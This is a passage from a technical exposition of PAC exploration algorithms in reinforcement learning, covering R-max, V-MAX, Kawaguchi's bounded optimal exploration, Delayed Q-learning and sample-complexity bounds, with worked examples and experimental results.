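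E3 relies on the agent being able to carry out an exploration plan, but in a game the opponent may be able to block it. Suppose that in some state the agent has a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.3 and keeps it there, and a risky one. If it takes the risky action, the opponent's move determines whether it receives 1 and stays or goes to a state it has never visited. When an E3 agent that plans for the worst case considers exploiting, it values the unvisited state at 0, so the risky action guarantees nothing and the safe one looks better. When it considers exploring, it cannot guarantee any chance of reaching the new state, because the opponent can always keep it out. The agent therefore takes the safe action and receives 0.3 per step, even if the new state would give 1 per step forever.

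An R-max agent assumes the new state gives a reward of 1 per step. The risky action therefore guarantees 1 per step in its model, so the agent takes it. The opponent can then either give the agent a reward of 1 at every step or let it reach the new state. If that state turns out to be poor, the agent corrects its model and, if it can get back, returns to the safe action.

Brafman and Tennenholtz think a straightforward adaptation of E3 to such games is unlikely to work, though they do not prove that E3 cannot be adapted. In 2000 they had extended E3 to single-controller games, where only one player influences the transitions. R-max is simpler than that algorithm and obtains more reward.

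Another way around the problem is to let the learner control both players while it explores. He and Parker (2026) do this in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, for games that need not be zero-sum. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. They plan exploration much as E3 does, rewarding the learner only for reaching something unknown. In a test game with sparse, delayed rewards, their method needed 43 million sampled trajectories, while choosing joint actions at random needed 730 million. The method suits a simulator or a cooperative training phase. R-max needs no cooperation, but it guarantees only the reward the agent can secure against a worst-case opponent.

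### The algorithm

Brafman and Tennenholtz use the word "entry" for a state together with one action by each player. In an MDP an entry is simply a state-action pair. For $N$ states, the agent's model has $N+1$, the extra one being the fictitious state $s_0$. At the start every entry pays $R_{\max}$ and leads to $s_0$ with certainty, and $s_0$ leads back to itself. The agent then repeats the following steps:

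1. Compute the policy with the best guaranteed average reward over the next $T$ steps, and follow it for $T$ steps or until an entry becomes known.
2. After each step, record which state came next. If the entry is new, also replace its reward in the model with the observed one.
3. When an entry has $K_1$ recorded visits, mark it as known and replace its jump to $s_0$ with the observed frequencies.

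The agent has to see the opponent's actions and know $R_{\max}$ in advance. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that the agent could instead start with a guess for $R_{\max}$ and raise it whenever a reward reaches that guess, but they warn that the agent might not explore enough if the guess is too low.

In E3, the fictitious state $s_0$ has reward 0 in the exploitation plan and $R_{\max}$ in the exploration plan. In R-max, its reward is always $R_{\max}$, while known state-action pairs keep their real rewards, so a single calculation trades off exploration against exploitation. With discounting, the value of $s_0$ is $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

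A combination lock with states 0, 1 and 2 shows how this works. Going "back" (B) returns the agent to state 0, as before. The only reward is 1 for going "forward" (F) in state 2, which keeps the agent there. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, so every pair starts with a Q-value of 10. One visit makes a pair known, and the agent breaks every tie in favour of B.

| Step | State and action | Q(0,F) | Q(0,B) | Q(1,F) | Q(1,B) | Q(2,F) | Q(2,B) |
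|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0, back | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0, forward | 9 | 8.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1, back | 9 | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0, forward | 9 | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 1, forward | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 | 7.29 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 2, back | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 | 7.29 | 10 | 7.29 |
| 7 | 0, forward | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 | 7.29 | 10 | 7.29 |
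| 8 | 1, forward | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 | 7.29 | 10 | 7.29 |
| 9 | 2, forward | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 | 7.29 | 10 | 7.29 |

After step 1 the agent knows that "back" leaves it in state 0. The best action there still looks worth 10, so "back" is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the agent switches to "forward". Step 5 lowers four values because the unexplored pairs are now one step further away than the model had assumed. By step 6 all the values are correct, although the agent has not yet received any reward. At step 9 it tries the last unknown pair and finds that it really is worth 10.

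With lucky guesses, the agent would have taken "forward" three times and received its first reward at step 3. In state 2, it would then see a tie between "forward", which it knows is worth 10, and "back", which it assumes is worth 10. If it stays with "forward", it behaves optimally forever while knowing only three of the six pairs. As Brafman and Tennenholtz remark, an agent may follow an optimal policy without knowing it is optimal.

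### The implicit explore or exploit lemma

Let $M$ be the true game and $L$ the set of unknown entries. Let $M_L$ be the same game, except that every entry in $L$ pays $R_{\max}$ and leads to $s_0$. Write $U_M(\pi,\rho)$ for the expected average reward over $T$ steps in $M$ when the agent follows $\pi$ and the opponent follows $\rho$, and $U^*$ for the highest average the agent could guarantee if it knew $M$. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the agent's policy, which is optimal in $M_L$. Then for every opponent policy $\rho$ and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, at least one of the following holds:

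- The agent's average reward $U_M(\hat{\pi},\rho)$ is at least $U^* - \alpha$.
- The agent meets an unknown entry within $T$ steps with probability at least $\alpha/R_{\max}$.

The proof starts with the optimism of $M_L$. Take a policy $\pi^*$ that guarantees $U^*$ in $M$ and run it in $M_L$. The two games are identical until the agent meets an unknown entry, and from then on $M_L$ pays $R_{\max}$ at every step, which $M$ cannot exceed. So $\pi^*$ guarantees at least $U^*$ in $M_L$ too. Since $\hat{\pi}$ is optimal there, it guarantees at least as much:

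$$U_{M_L}(\hat{\pi},\rho) \ge U^* \quad \text{for every } \rho.$$

This is a statement about the model, and the agent lives in $M$. To see how far apart the two can be, let $p$ be the probability that the agent meets an unknown entry within $T$ steps. The paths that avoid unknown entries have the same probabilities and rewards in both games, so they contribute equally to both averages. On the other paths the average reward is between 0 and $R_{\max}$ in either game, and together they have probability $p$. They can therefore create a difference of at most $p R_{\max}$:

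$$U_M(\hat{\pi},\rho) \ge U_{M_L}(\hat{\pi},\rho) - p R_{\max} \ge U^* - p R_{\max}.$$

If $p$ is below $\alpha/R_{\max}$, the right-hand side is above $U^* - \alpha$ and the first statement holds. Otherwise the second one does.

With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, the agent either comes within 0.1 of the best guaranteed average or has at least a one in ten chance of collecting new data. It cannot tell in advance which will happen, because the outcome can depend on the opponent. E3's lemma guarantees that a good policy of one kind or the other exists, but the agent has to work out which. In R-max, the same policy covers both cases. An opponent who wants to prevent learning has to keep the agent among known entries, where the model correctly predicts what the agent will earn.

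The agent has only an estimate of $M_L$, with slightly wrong probabilities. Brafman and Tennenholtz handle this error by extending the Simulation Lemma to games. Their version allows each probability to be off by $\varepsilon/(N T R_{\max})$, without the square that E3 needed. With $k$ actions per player there are $Nk^2$ entries, so the agent can visit unknown entries at most $Nk^2K_1$ times. Each stretch of $T$ steps in which it falls short of its target has a reasonable chance of including one of these visits, so there can be only polynomially many such stretches. Once the agent has acted well for long enough to make up for them, its average reward is within $2\varepsilon$ of the target, with probability at least $1-\delta$. As with E3, the target is the best value among policies that come close to their long-run average within $T$ steps.

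The theorem holds even if the opponent keeps some entries hidden forever. Against a weak opponent, the agent could earn more than its guaranteed value, but R-max does not ensure that it will. Brafman and Tennenholtz left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can ensure this.

### Five hundred billion visits

The number of visits that makes an entry known is

$$K_1 = \max\left(\left\lceil\frac{4NTR_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil^3,\ \left\lceil -6\ln^3\frac{\delta}{6Nk^2}\right\rceil\right) + 1.$$

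For $N = 10$, $T = 20$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first term is $8{,}000^3$, or about $5 \times 10^{11}$. The second is about 3,700 for two actions and $\delta = 0.05$. An MDP with 10 states and two actions has 20 state-action pairs, so the agent may need about $10^{13}$ visits to learn all of them, which would take about 325 years at a thousand steps per second.

Much of this comes from a loose calculation. The proof requires estimating each probability to within $\varepsilon/(2NTR_{\max})$, here 1/4,000, but it uses a form of the Chernoff bound in which the error shrinks only with the inverse cube root of the number of visits. Applying the bound directly at that accuracy gives about 270 million visits. Later analyses lowered the threshold further, but it remained far too high for experiments. Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote that they had "little intuition" about how well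 R-max would do in practice. They expected realistic environments to have so many states that a polynomial bound would be of little use.

People who implement R-max therefore choose a much smaller threshold by experiment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) does this for QR-Max, a variant of R-max for tasks where the reward depends on what the agent did earlier, such as fetching a coffee before going to the office. R-max relearns how the agent moves at each stage of the task, whereas QR-Max learns it once. On a 12 × 9 office map, QR-Max took about 24,000 steps to find a policy statistically indistinguishable from the optimal one, and R-max took about 272,000. The paper proves that QR-Max is PAC-MDP for thresholds derived from concentration bounds, but its experiments use a threshold of 39, set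 "empirically". After 39 visits, the estimate of a probability near one half still has a standard error of 0.08.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, argues that PAC-MDP algorithms in general explore too much and collect little reward for a long time, and that the papers proposing them either report few experiments or tune the parameters to values the guarantee doesn't cover. The criticism is fair as far as the theorems go. A tuned agent may do very well, but its performance is an empirical finding about the environments tested, and the proof explains only why the general approach makes sense.

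### V-MAX: using the data before the threshold

Some of the waste comes from ignoring data. Rao and Whiteson (2012), in *V-MAX*, describe a discounted version of R-max in which the model does not change until a pair has been visited $m$ times. They consider a single state with two actions, one that always pays 0 and one that always pays $R_{\max}$. Until one of the pairs becomes known, the agent has no reason to prefer either action, however many zeros it has seen. (The original R-max would do better here, because it assumes fixed rewards and records them on the first visit. It ignores transition data in the same way, though.)

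Their remedy is to be optimistic only about the visits still to come. After $n$ of $m$ visits to a pair, V-MAX computes

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \frac{n}{m}\left(\hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat{T}(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}\tilde{Q}(s',a')\right) + \left(1-\frac{n}{m}\right)V_{\max},$$

where $\hat{R}$ and $\hat{T}$ are averages over the visits so far and $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Before the first visit this is $V_{\max}$, as in R-max, and after $m$ visits it is the ordinary estimate. With $m = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a single zero lowers the value of the bad action from 10 to 9.99. The good action stays at 10, and the agent never tries the bad one again.

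The effect can be large. In the three-state lock with $m = 100$ and ties again going to "back", the R-max agent keeps returning to the start until it has made each mistake a hundred times, and it receives its first reward at step 603. The V-MAX agent receives its first reward at step 10 and then stays where it is.

Rao and Whiteson show that the agent can stop exploring this quickly without missing something valuable, because new data can never raise a V-MAX value. Each visit replaces an imagined sample of the highest possible value with a real one, which cannot be better. The current value is therefore at least as high as the value the agent would compute once it had $m$ samples of every pair. With high probability, that later value is no more than $\varepsilon$ below the true value. V-MAX thus remains optimistic up to a small error, and its bound on the number of bad steps is identical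 to R-max's.

Rao and Whiteson compared the algorithms over 25,000 steps in two small MDPs, averaging the results of 1,000 runs. In SixArms, the agent starts at a hub and tries to get to one of six outer states, but the most rewarding one is hard to reach. V-MAX collected far more reward than R-max and about as much as MBIE, an algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to rarely tried pairs. In Anchor, three states offer modest rewards for staying in them, and the agent has to give these up repeatedly to find a fourth state that gives 100 per step. V-MAX clearly outperformed MBIE in Anchor as well as R-max, which spent long periods collecting 40 or 60 per step.

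They also compared V-MAX with MoR-MAX, a variant of R-max with a better theoretical bound. The bound did not predict performance at this scale, and MoR-MAX did worst of all in SixArms. MoR-MAX keeps collecting fresh batches of $m$ samples and adopts a new batch whenever it gives a lower value. If the agent fails to reach a rare state in any one batch, it may give up on that state, so it needs a larger $m$ to reduce this risk.

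V-MAX was also easy to tune, since its results hardly changed once $m$ was large. This is partly because a pair's value falls short of $V_{\max}$ by roughly $(n/m)(R_{\max}-\hat{R})$ when $n$ is much smaller than $m$. A larger $m$ then shrinks all these shortfalls by the same factor, without changing their order.

Kawaguchi's complaint also applies to these experiments. Rao and Whiteson's theorem requires $m$ to be of order $(|S|+\ln(|S||A|/\delta))R_{\max}^2/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$. For SixArms, which has seven states and six actions, this is about 2.2 million, ignoring constants, when $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = R_{\max}$. Their experiments used values of $m$ up to 2,000. With 2.2 million, no state-action pair could have become known in 25,000 steps. Zhang, Tang and Yao still found both R-max and V-MAX overly cautious in practice. Their paper *Increasingly Cautious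 Optimism for Practical PAC-MDP Exploration* proposes versions of each that cut exploration off earlier and remain PAC-MDP.

### Bounded optimal exploration: a lower target

Kawaguchi keeps a guarantee at practical settings by promising less. The agent imagines $h$ extra visits to each pair, all of which lead to the best possible next state. With known rewards, its value for a pair with $n$ real visits is

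$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \frac{\sum_{s'} n(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde{V}(s')\right] + h\max_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde{V}(s')\right]}{n+h},$$

where $n(s,a,s')$ counts the visits that led to $s'$. The comparator is no longer the best policy for the true MDP. It is the "$h$-reachable" optimal value, the value of the most accurate model the agent could obtain from its current one with $h$ more samples of each pair. For every $h$, the agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of this value on all but a polynomial number of steps. Kawaguchi calls the property PAC-RMDP($h$), with R for "reachable". If $h$ is large enough, the reachable value is itself within $\varepsilon$ of the true optimum, and the ordinary PAC-MDP guarantee returns.

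A small $h$ helps because the imagined visits lose their influence quickly. After 100 real visits with $h = 1$, they account for 1/101 of the estimate, while the sampling error is still of order 1/10. By then the agent has stopped visiting pairs just to learn about them, although it keeps refining its model of the pairs it uses. A PAC-MDP algorithm has to keep exploring until the sampling error is also small.

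Kawaguchi tested this on a chain of five states, with the largest reward at the far end and a small reward that can keep the agent near the start. In a harder version, the first move along the chain succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the average reward per step after 3,000 steps, over 1,000 runs. BEB and BOLT are Bayesian algorithms, run with the parameters their proofs require.

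| Algorithm | Standard chain | Harder chain |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-RMDP, $h = 1$ | 0.357 | 0.339 |
| PAC-RMDP, $h = 8$ | 0.343 | 0.715 |
| PAC-RMDP, $h = 16$ | 0.328 | 0.678 |
| MBIE, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 0.160 | 0.270 |
| MBIE, $\varepsilon = 10{,}000$ | 0.267 | 0.697 |
| BEB | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| BOLT | 0.240 | 0.377 |

No value in these chains can exceed 20, so MBIE with $\varepsilon = 10{,}000$ has no meaningful guarantee. Yet it earned far more reward than MBIE with a meaningful tolerance, and it nearly matched the best result on the harder chain. This supports the criticism that PAC-MDP algorithms perform well mainly when their users give up the guarantee.

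The harder chain also shows the risk of a small $h$. With $h = 1$ the agent often got stuck in the first state, and the middle 80 per cent of runs ranged from 0.196 to 0.772. The guarantee was too weak to help, because one more sample of each pair will usually not reveal a move that works one time in twenty. The user therefore still has to choose $h$ to suit an environment the agent does not yet know. For comparison, Kawaguchi's formula for an $h$ that restores the full guarantee gives about 7,000 on the five-state chain with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

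Kawaguchi adapted the method to continuous states and found a similar pattern. In the mountain car problem, where an underpowered car must back away from its goal before it can climb to it, $h = 10$ earned the most reward. A PAC-MDP algorithm reached the goal several times but kept exploring, and it stopped exploring quickly only when its tolerance was larger than any possible total reward. Both algorithms ran with $\delta = 0.9$, so even the weaker guarantee was only assured to hold with probability at least 0.1, although values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 gave qualitatively the same behaviour.

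## The known state-action MDP and its general theorem

The proofs for E3 and R-max have the same outline. Each compares the true environment with one that is identical on the known part but has an absorbing state in place of the rest, and each concludes that the agent either acts well or soon learns something. Strehl, Li and Littman turned this outline into a theorem about a class of algorithms. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2012), first presented in 2006, gave an early version, and Strehl and colleagues published the general theorem in 2009.

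### A fictitious state for every unknown pair

Let $M$ be the true MDP, $K$ a set of state-action pairs and $Q(s,a)$ the agent's current estimates. The known state-action MDP, $M_K$, has the same rewards and transition probabilities as $M$ for every pair in $K$. For each pair $(s,a)$ outside $K$ it has an extra state $z_{s,a}$. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads there with certainty, and every action in $z_{s,a}$ leads back to it. The agent receives $(1-\gamma)Q(s,a)$ on the step into this state and on every later step, for a total of

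$$(1-\gamma)\,Q(s,a)\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = Q(s,a).$$

In $M_K$, the value of an unknown state-action pair equals the agent's current estimate of it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an estimate of 7, the extra state gives a reward of 0.7 per step forever.

An estimate of 0 gives the absorbing state of E3's exploitation plan, and an estimate of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ gives the absorbing state of R-max. The definition also covers estimates in between, which matters for algorithms that lower their estimates gradually. In the 2006 version, an unknown pair gave a single reward of $Q(s,a)$ and then led to a state with reward 0. The total was the same, but that single reward could be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Spreading the reward over time keeps every reward between 0 and 1.

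As in E3, the agent has only estimates of the true probabilities, so it plans in an empirical copy, $\hat{M}_K$, rather than in $M_K$. The proof uses $M_K$ to compare the environment $M$ with this copy, since $M_K$ differs from $M$ only outside $K$ and from $\hat{M}_K$ only inside $K$. Szita and Szepesvári (2010) use a similar auxiliary MDP in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* and point out that the agent does not know it.

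The set $K$ can also be defined solely for the proof. It may be any set that depends only on the agent's history, even if the agent cannot compute it. An escape event occurs whenever the agent takes a state-action pair outside the current $K$.

### The three conditions

The theorem is about greedy algorithms, which keep an estimate $Q_t(s,a)$ for every pair and always take an action with the highest estimate. Write $V_t(s)$ for the highest estimate in state $s$, $\pi_t$ for the greedy policy at time $t$, and $V_{\max}$ for an upper bound on the true values and on the estimates. The set $K_t$ may change only when an escape occurs or the agent changes an estimate. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following hold for all states and times:

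1. Optimism: $V_t(s) \ge V^*(s) - \varepsilon$.
2. Accuracy: $V_t(s) - V^{\pi_t}_{M_{K_t}}(s) \le \varepsilon$.
3. Bounded learning: escapes and changes to the estimates together number at most $\zeta$.

Then, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the agent's policy is within $4\varepsilon$ of optimal from its current state on all but

$$O\left(\frac{V_{\max}\,\zeta}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

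steps.

Optimism means that the agent expects at least the best achievable value, up to $\varepsilon$. Accuracy means that its actual value in $M_K$ would be close to what it expects. If it gets much less in the true MDP, the cause must be an escape or a change of policy, and $\zeta$ limits how often either can happen.

The optimism condition applies only to the action with the highest estimated value in each state. The 2006 version required every estimate to be at least $Q^*(s,a) - \varepsilon$, which ruled out algorithms that underestimate suboptimal actions by more than $\varepsilon$.

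### Where the four epsilons come from

Let $H = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$ be the horizon, and let $W$ be the event that the agent escapes or changes an estimate within the next $H$ steps. As before, $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the whole learning algorithm regarded as one policy. A second argument $H$ means that only the first $H$ rewards count. The proof is a chain of inequalities:

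$$\begin{aligned}
V_M^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) &\ge V_M^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t,H)\\
&\ge V_{M_K}^{\pi_t}(s_t,H) - 2V_{\max}\Pr(W)\\
&\ge V_{M_K}^{\pi_t}(s_t) - \varepsilon - 2V_{\max}\Pr(W)\\
&\ge V_t(s_t) - 2\varepsilon - 2V_{\max}\Pr(W)\\
&\ge V^*(s_t) - 3\varepsilon - 2V_{\max}\Pr(W).
\end{aligned}$$

The top line drops the rewards after step $H$, which cannot raise the value because no reward is negative. The next line moves from the true MDP to $M_K$. Until $W$ happens, the agent follows $\pi_t$ and takes only known pairs, on which the two MDPs are identical. Once $W$ happens, the agent may lose the reward it would still have collected in $M_K$, which is at most $2V_{\max}$. Restoring the later rewards subtracts one $\varepsilon$ from the bound, by the choice of $H$. The accuracy condition subtracts another, and optimism subtracts a third.

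The bound is $2V_{\max}$ because values in $M_K$ can exceed $V_{\max}$. Suppose the environment contains a single prize of 1, so that no value exceeds 1. In $M_K$ the agent could collect the prize and then take an unknown pair whose estimate is still 1, for a total of nearly 2. Strehl and colleagues prove that the agent can never get more than $V_{\max}$ from real rewards plus $V_{\max}$ from a fictitious state.

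If $\Pr(W)$ is below $\varepsilon/(2V_{\max})$, the last term adds less than $\varepsilon$ to the other $3\varepsilon$, so the agent is within $4\varepsilon$ of optimal. Under this condition, running the algorithm with $\varepsilon = 0.025$ gets the agent within 0.1 of optimal.

We still have to count the steps at which $\Pr(W)$ is higher. The first of them starts a block of $H$ steps, and the first one after each block ends starts the next. Each block produces an escape or a changed estimate with probability at least $\varepsilon/(2V_{\max})$, so we can treat it as a coin toss in which either event counts as heads. The whole run can contain at most $\zeta$ heads. By a Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, a coin with heads probability $p$ produces $k$ heads within $O((k/p)\ln(1/\delta))$ tosses with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of blocks is therefore of order $(V_{\max}\zeta/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\delta)$,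 and multiplying by $H$ gives the bound in the theorem. The second $\delta$ in the failure probability accounts for the chance that the coin takes more tosses than this.

For $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 10$, the coin lands heads on average at least once every 200 tosses, and each toss takes 47 steps, so the bound is about 9,400 steps per escape. All of these steps count as bad, although the agent may be acting well on many of them.

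### R-max as a special case

For R-max, $K_t$ contains the pairs the agent has tried at least $m$ times. Each pair can cause at most $m$ escapes before it joins $K_t$ permanently, and the agent recomputes its estimates only when a pair joins. So $\zeta$ is at most $SAm$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions.

The other two conditions, accuracy and optimism, follow if every policy has nearly the same value in $\hat{M}_K$ as in $M_K$. Accuracy holds because the agent's estimates are then close to its policy's value in $M_K$. Optimism holds because the estimates are also close to the best value in $M_K$, which is at least $V^*$ since $M_K$ overvalues whatever it replaces.

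How many visits does that take? By the Simulation Lemma, the mean reward and the next-state distribution of each known pair must be accurate to within order $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/V_{\max}$. A mean reward is one number, and the number of samples it needs does not depend on $S$. To bound the total error in a distribution over $S$ next states, one has to control the error for every subset of them. There are $2^S$ subsets, and the logarithm of this number puts a factor of $S$ into the threshold:

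$$m = O\left(\frac{V_{\max}^2\,\bigl(S + \ln(SA/\delta)\bigr)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\right).$$

If the designer knows nothing better than $V_{\max} = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the theorem then gives

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}\right)$$

bad steps, where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are missing.

With 10 states, 2 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, which is a tenth of the largest possible value, the term in brackets is about 16 and the rest of the formula is 40,000. The threshold is therefore about 640,000 visits per pair if the unstated constant is 1, for a total of up to 12.8 million visits across the 20 pairs. The bound on bad steps is about 18 billion, with its own constant also set to 1. Most of the difference comes from the coin-toss argument, which allows for an environment where the agent keeps trying to reach an unknown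 pair but rarely succeeds.

The theorem is still in use. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) studies agents that try to influence how other agents learn. It turns the problem into a finite MDP and applies the R-max bound.

### Accurate data, outdated estimates

R-max solves its whole model each time a pair becomes known, which is slow when there are many states. In 2006, Strehl and colleagues proposed a version that needs less computation per step, called RTDP-RMAX after real-time dynamic programming. After each step, the agent updates only the estimate for the state-action pair it has just tried, and only if it has tried that pair $m$ times. New information then spreads slowly from state to state, so a pair may have accurate data but an outdated estimate.

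Counting such a pair as known would violate the accuracy condition, so the proof puts a pair in $K_t$ only if the agent has tried it $m$ times and another update from the model would lower its estimate by at most a small $\varepsilon_1$. Escapes now include visits to well-sampled pairs with outdated estimates. Each of these visits lowers an estimate by more than $\varepsilon_1$, which limits how many can occur. The bound on bad steps is therefore the same as for R-max up to logarithmic factors.

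Strehl and colleagues tested R-max and RTDP-RMAX on a seven-state MDP in which the most rewarding states are the hardest to reach. They counted the steps each agent took to collect a total reward of 15,000 and the Bellman updates it made to individual state-action pairs. With up to 100 samples per pair in the model, R-max took 11,286 steps and 336,384 updates, while RTDP-RMAX took 11,127 steps and 4,438 updates. An optimal agent needed 9,213 steps and a random one 90,252. On random MDPs with 50 states, R-max earned more reward per step but needed much more computation. The researchers again tuned the thresholds, to 9 visits for R-max and a single visit for RTDP-RMAX.

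### Delayed Q-learning: known without counting

Delayed Q-learning was the first model-free algorithm with a PAC-MDP proof. It stores a value estimate for each state-action pair but no transition probabilities. The estimates start high. Once the agent has taken a pair $m$ times, it averages $r + \gamma V(s')$ over those steps, where $r$ is the reward and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state at the time. If the average is at least $2\varepsilon_1$ below the current estimate, the agent replaces the estimate with the average plus $\varepsilon_1$. Otherwise it keeps the estimate. It discards the samples in both cases. If an attempted update fails and no pair's estimate changed while the agent was collecting the samples, the agent stops trying to update that pair until some estimate changes.

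For the proof, Strehl and colleagues let $K_t$ be the set of pairs with

$$Q_t(s,a) - \left(R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V_t(s')\right) \le 3\varepsilon_1.$$

The left-hand side is the Bellman error, the amount by which an exact update would lower the estimate. The agent cannot compute it, because it contains the true rewards and probabilities.

Whether a state-action pair is known depends on its Bellman error and has little to do with how often the agent has tried it. In the three-state lock of the previous section, the initial estimate for going forward from state 2 is 10, and an exact update gives $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, so this pair is in $K$ before the agent has ever tried it. A pair can also leave $K$. Suppose going forward from state 0 has an estimate of 9 and leads to state 1, whose value is 10. The Bellman error is zero. If the agent later finds that state 1 is worth only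 9, an exact update for the pair at state 0 would give 8.1. The error is then 0.9, so for small $\varepsilon_1$ the pair leaves $K$, even if the agent has tried it a thousand times.

Giving the extra states value $Q(s,a)$ helps meet the accuracy condition, because the agent's estimate then equals the value in $M_K$ outside $K$, however far the estimate has fallen. Inside $K$, each step adds an error of at most $3\varepsilon_1$, and these errors have a discounted sum of at most $3\varepsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\varepsilon_1 = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/3$ makes this bound equal to $\varepsilon$. Optimism holds because the agent averages values no lower than the true ones, and the extra $\varepsilon_1$ makes up for sampling error.

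To bound the escapes, note that each successful update lowers an estimate by at least $\varepsilon_1$. There can be at most $1/(\varepsilon_1(1-\gamma))$ updates per pair, which in the ten-state example is 600. With high probability, a pair outside $K$ gets an update within $2m$ visits. The number $m$ has no factor of $S$, because the agent is estimating one mean and not a whole distribution. The total comes to

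$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8}\right).$$

Compared with the R-max bound, this bound is smaller by a factor of $S$ and larger by a factor of $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2)$. In the example the second factor is 200, so Delayed Q-learning would have the smaller bound only with more than 200 states. For Delayed Q-learning, Strehl and colleagues also state the constant in $m$, and a single attempted update takes about 3 million visits.

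### Starting from better estimates

An admissible heuristic is a function $U(s,a)$ that never falls below $Q^*(s,a)$. It can replace $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the initial estimate. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$ and a robot gets a single reward of 1 when it reaches a goal and nothing afterwards. No value exceeds 1, so $V_{\max}$ falls from 20 to 1. An action that leaves the robot at least 20 steps from the goal is worth at most $0.95^{20}$, or 0.36, whatever obstacles are in the way.

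Better initial estimates mean less exploration. If $U(s,a)$ is more than $\varepsilon$ below $V^*(s)$, some other action in that state always looks better to an R-max agent, and with high probability it never tries $a$ at all. The bound becomes

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{V_{\max}^3\,S\,N_U}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^3}\right),$$

where $N_U$ is the number of pairs with $U(s,a) \ge V^*(s) - \varepsilon$. In the robot's case, the factor $V_{\max}^3$ alone is 8,000 times smaller than without the heuristic.

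For Delayed Q-learning the bound is

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{V_{\max}^3\sum_{(s,a)}\max(0,\,U(s,a)-V^*(s))}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^4}\right).$$

The bound for Delayed Q-learning depends on how many initial estimates exceed the true values and by how much. If $U(s,a)$ is $V^*(s) + \varepsilon$ for every pair, R-max still has to sample each pair $m$ times, whereas Delayed Q-learning has very little to correct. Neither guarantee holds if the heuristic is too low for the best action, since the agent may then never try it.

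### How many bad steps are unavoidable?

Strehl and colleagues prove a lower bound with an MDP that consists of many separate gambling problems. In each state, one action gives a reward of $0.5 + \varepsilon$ for certain. The others pay 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, except that in some states one of them pays with probability $0.5 + 2\varepsilon$. After each gamble the agent moves on to a random state. What it learns in one state is useless in the others, and telling two such similar coins apart takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses. The result is at least

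$$\Omega\left(\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{S}{\delta}\right)$$

bad steps in the worst case. The proof assumes that the policy is deterministic and changes only in the state the agent has just visited, and the bound leaves out the discount factor.

Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, removed both restrictions and raised the bound to

$$\Omega\left(\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

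Their example has a waiting state, a choice state, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. From the choice state, every action leads to the good or the bad state with equal probability, except for one action that leads to the good state with probability $1/2 + 16\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this probability is 0.58. The agent then stays in the good or bad state for about 19 steps, so the small difference in probability has a large effect on the value. Finding the best action takes on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2)$ attempts per action.

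The third factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the waiting state, where the agent spends about 21 steps on each round. All actions there are equally good, so the agent can't make a mistake or learn anything. But Kakade's definition also counts the steps before a wrong choice, so each mistake counts about 21 times. Szita and Szepesvári mention another definition that counts only steps where the action itself is worth less than $V^*(s) - \varepsilon$, which would exclude the waiting steps.

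### Closing the gap

In the ten-state example, the lower bound is 40,000 and R-max's bound is 1.6 billion, both ignoring constants and logarithms. The gap left a lot of room for improvement.

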